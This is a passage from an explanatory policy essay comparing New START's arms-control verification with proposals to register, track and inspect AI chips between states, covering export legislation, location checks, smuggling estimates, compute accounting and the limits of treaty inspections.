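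The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the Commerce Department. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the options include inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location. Inspections would resemble those under New START, while company statements would be closer to declarations that nobody checks.

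Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. If a company knew when the auditors were coming, it could bring missing chips back for the day. The concern is reasonable, but the wording would not stop the department from ordering audits at short notice. New START reduced this risk by letting inspectors choose the site after they arrived in the country.

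Location signals would avoid some of this problem. In the version that Belfield considers best developed, a server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because network congestion can also cause a delay. (A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, not "a few microseconds" late as Belfield says.) The check can show which region a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is computing.

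The industry has publicly questioned whether such tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and, Newsroom America reports, did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

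The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since it was among three chip-security bills being considered for the same package in November.

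If it passes, the Act will cover American chips abroad but not those inside the United States. The United States would learn more about where other countries' chips are without declaring any of its own.

### Notices of training runs

Laws on declaring training runs have so far required companies to inform their regulators, not states to inform each other. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition, or after learning that it will. A developer planning a very large run may therefore have to give notice before the run is complete. The notice does not have to list the chips used or say where they are.

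An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required US companies to report very large training runs and very large clusters, including the clusters' locations. In 2024, Belfield treated these reports as the starting point for a more ambitious system of audits and usage records. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

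## Where the comparison between missiles and AI chips strains

New START's final limits allowed each side at most 800 launchers and bombers. By late 2025, the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of 800 chips every little over two hours.

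Nobody outside the industry has an exact count of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and for most of its figures the top of the likely range is about twice the bottom.

A database can easily hold records for 20 million chips. Checking that many chips in person is harder, so several proposals would register clusters or inspect a random sample of chips. Computing power is concentrated enough for this to work at the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026 was at 86 sites, fewer than the number of silos at the F.E. Warren missile base alone.

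The other 56 percent is much harder to cover. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a developer evading a ban could split a large training run among many sites with, say, 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but if it holds, a register of only the largest clusters would miss many of the chips that matter. A low threshold, such as the 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would cover more of them but make the list far longer. Choosing the threshold is probably a bigger problem than the number of chips.

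### Chips that nobody declared

Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port, but not chips, which sit indoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. The images show the main halls, cooling equipment, electrical substations and rows of backup generators, but not the chips. The study concentrates on sites that draw at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may occupy ordinary buildings and be hard to identify from above.

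A current AI chip draws about one kilowatt, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a 50-megawatt site could run about 25,000 chips. Baker took 10,000 chips running for a year as the low end of a serious violation. Those chips would need only about 20 megawatts, so a state could commit such a violation at a site that is hard to recognise by satellite.

Public trackers also depend on leads. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, and the builders of a secret site would try to stay out of all of these. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, shows only three of the 86 sites in China and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more sites, but they do not publish how many.

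Smuggling makes the opening count uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. (A chip that can do twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two "H100-equivalents".) The estimate's 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips.

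Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's customs data show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is visible because both governments kept records of the same trade.

These smugglers were evading American export controls, which China never agreed to enforce, and selling the chips inside China is not illegal. Smuggling on this scale therefore does not prove that China would break a treaty it had signed, but it does mean that other governments would struggle to check China's first declaration. Epoch AI's range runs from 211,000 to 1,086,000 physical chips. The gap is almost nine times the 100,000 chips at the high end of Baker's range for a serious violation.

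Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could compare the makers' output with the buyers' declarations, just as they could compare the two sets of customs records. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips made up about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Those chips come from a separate supply chain, which inspectors would also need to access.

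Monitoring factories would not cover chips already sold, but those chips should matter less over time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would fall from about 3 percent of the world total to about 0.3 percent in two years. That decline would be reassuring under an agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals, but much less so under a ban on training runs above a fixed size, because the smuggled chips could still do as much work as before.

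Baker recounts that the IAEA's earlier inspection system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments greatly strengthened the system after Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. A chip registry that began with declared data centres would have the same weakness until governments added ways to search for undeclared ones.

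### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, call a technology "distinguishable" if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Long-range missiles fit this definition well, because their closest civilian equivalents are space rockets, and in the 1970s space launch centres looked nothing like isolated fields of underground missile silos. By contrast, an operator can switch an AI chip from answering customers' questions to training a prohibited model within hours, without removing it from its rack.

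A chip registry can set an upper bound on how much computing a state could do, but it cannot show what computing the state did. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that partly addresses this, called compute accounting. Each data centre keeps a log of its chips' work, inspectors verify the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The accounts of chip use would have to be very thorough. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors could confirm what the chips did in 95 percent of those hours, the other 360,000 chip-hours would still be enough, at full speed, for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is above the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban a training run. At half speed, it would take two such months to reach the same total.

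Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six ways to check such accounts:

- security features in the chips that log their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, combined with rerunning some of the declared work on trusted machines
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
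- national intelligence

Each verification method could in principle reveal violations on its own, and a state could combine them so that if one failed, another could still work. The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but a government might be able to keep a small, loyal team quiet. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

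Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites other experts, whose estimates for verification hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Scher and Thiergart also suggest making the hardware itself easier to distinguish. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would carry text answers to users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Inspectors could then check the wiring instead of every program. This looks promising for chips that companies use only to run finished models, though owners could no longer freely switch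 those chips to training.

New START offers little guidance on how to verify what AI chips are being used for. Its inspectors could count the covered reentry vehicles on a missile by looking at them, but an inspector can learn almost nothing about the program running on a rack of chips by looking at the rack.

### Serial numbers and cryptographic keys

A dishonest owner could have copied New START's identifiers, and printed serial numbers on chips would have the same weakness. Chips are also small and easy to swap. An operator could remove 1,000 working chips and put their labels on broken ones, and an inspector who read only the labels would not detect the swap.

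A cryptographic key would be harder to fake than a label. Each chip would hold a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip, and use it to sign answers to challenges like those in the location checks that Belfield describes. An inspector would check each signature against a matching public key in the register. A copied label could not produce the signature. The reply would also confirm that the chip was switched on, and an inspector could query thousands of chips remotely in a day, while New START's inspectors could visit only one site at a time.

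This method is secure only if the key stays inside the chip. If a state extracted it, another device could sign in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart point out that the state could then fake the chip's location. They consider this the main security problem for remote location checks, and think existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced government. Chip makers would have to build better protection into new chips or add a secure processor beside old ones. Even then, inspectors would probably want to visit some sites to check for tampering.

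Keys would also change who does the marking, since under New START each country numbered its own missiles. If Nvidia put the keys in its chips, China would have to trust an American company not to have built in a way to spy through them or switch them off. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends joint audits of hardware and software to rule out such "backdoors".

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

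New START's six-monthly updates suited arsenals that changed slowly. The American total of launchers and bombers fell by only about 7 percent between February 2011 and March 2012. If AI computing power grew steadily and tripled each year, it would increase by about 73 percent in six months. A six-monthly declaration would therefore omit more than 40 percent of the total by the time the next one was due. Updates every 90 days, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, would still leave out about a quarter just before each new declaration.

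Prompt delivery notices would solve most of this problem, just as notifications kept New START's database current. Satellites can also give some warning because large data centres take time to build, although developers can now go from empty land to a working site in under two years.

Training runs are harder to fit into the treaty's timetable. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. Under New START's five-day rule, a state could finish the run before its notice was due. An agreement that restricted such runs would need advance notice, continuous checks on what the chips were computing, or both.

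A limit on the number of chips would also loosen over time. The performance of individual AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. A state limited to 100,000 chips could therefore have about ten times as much computing power after five years if it kept replacing old chips with new ones. Setting the limit in H100-equivalents would prevent this, though only roughly, because the unit is based on chips' specifications rather than their real performance.

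New START kept the same three ceilings from signature to expiry. A fixed limit on AI chips would not hold capabilities steady, because better training methods would produce more capable models with the same chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction could require a new negotiation.

### Companies' secrets and governments' secrets

The governments that signed New START owned the weapons they declared, but most AI chips belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a government would need domestic law to obtain much of the information it had promised to declare.

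The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one using it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest. A register organised by owner could therefore list Oracle for chips on which OpenAI trains its models. If Oracle rented those chips to someone else, the entry would stay the same because neither their owner nor their location would have changed.

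Baker expects chip users to worry that verification would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. In response to concerns about disclosing the locations of data centres, Baker says that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons.

Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the power use and computing capacity of 96 large data centres, most of them in the United States, so declaring the locations of those sites would reveal little. Checking what happens inside them could reveal more. A missile base's coordinates do not reveal a missile's design, but an inspector checking a training run may need evidence about the code, data and model, which developers most want to protect.

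Vaynman and Volpe's research helps explain the difference. They compared 24 military technologies by how easily military uses could be distinguished from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used them. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors may see much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited inspections |
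| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: agreements almost always failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" because states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections would expose too much other information. They examine the effect of technology with other factors held equal, and do not argue that it determines the outcome.

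Checks on what AI chips compute probably belong in the dead zone, because permitted and forbidden work use the same chips and those chips serve much of the economy. Counting chips is easier, because inspectors can identify an AI chip without knowing its task, and a count discloses less than an examination of the chip's work. Baker's historical argument therefore supports a chip registry better than it supports the checks on use that many agreements would also need. Methods that give an inspector only a yes-or-no answer about a computation could limit what those checks disclose, but engineers have not yet shown that such methods can resist a determined government.

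Military data centres would be especially difficult to cover. New START could leave submarine shipyards uninspected because satellites tracked the submarines. Satellites can't count the chips inside a classified data centre, so exempting such sites from inspection would leave an obvious place to put chips for a forbidden project.

### Two parties and their consent

The United States and Russia had arsenals of similar size, so each had about as much to reveal as the other. AI computing power is far less evenly divided. Since 2022, about 72 percent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. Either government could think the exchange unfair, because the United States would have several times as many chips to declare, while China would have to reveal how far behind it was and perhaps how many smuggled chips it held.

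A treaty between the United States and China alone would leave out important places. The best chips come from Taiwan, much of the memory from South Korea, and the most advanced chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Malaysia has large data centres. New START needed no other country's cooperation to count Russian missiles, but a chip registry would need several countries to open their factories or share their records.

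Russia's suspension of New START shows a serious risk for an AI chip registry. A government that no longer wants to take part can stop its declarations and refuse inspections on the same day, however well the reporting forms are designed. Sending the data to an international body would not remove this risk, because the body would still depend on states for access.

The suspension is much weaker evidence against the record-keeping itself, since Russia gave political reasons and did not cite a failure of the database or the identifiers. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear arms control, including New START's. That record is encouraging but incomplete, since it cannot include violations that nobody discovered.

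A chip registry would lose its value faster after a suspension than New START's data did. When Russia stopped reporting, American analysts could still use its last declaration to rule out a large build-up nearly two years later. If computing power kept tripling every year, a two-year-old declaration of chips would cover only about a ninth of the current total. Reports from factories in other countries could fill part of the gap, because TSMC could keep reporting its deliveries after Washington or Beijing had stopped sharing data. Those reports would count new chips leaving the factory but would not show where buyers took them.
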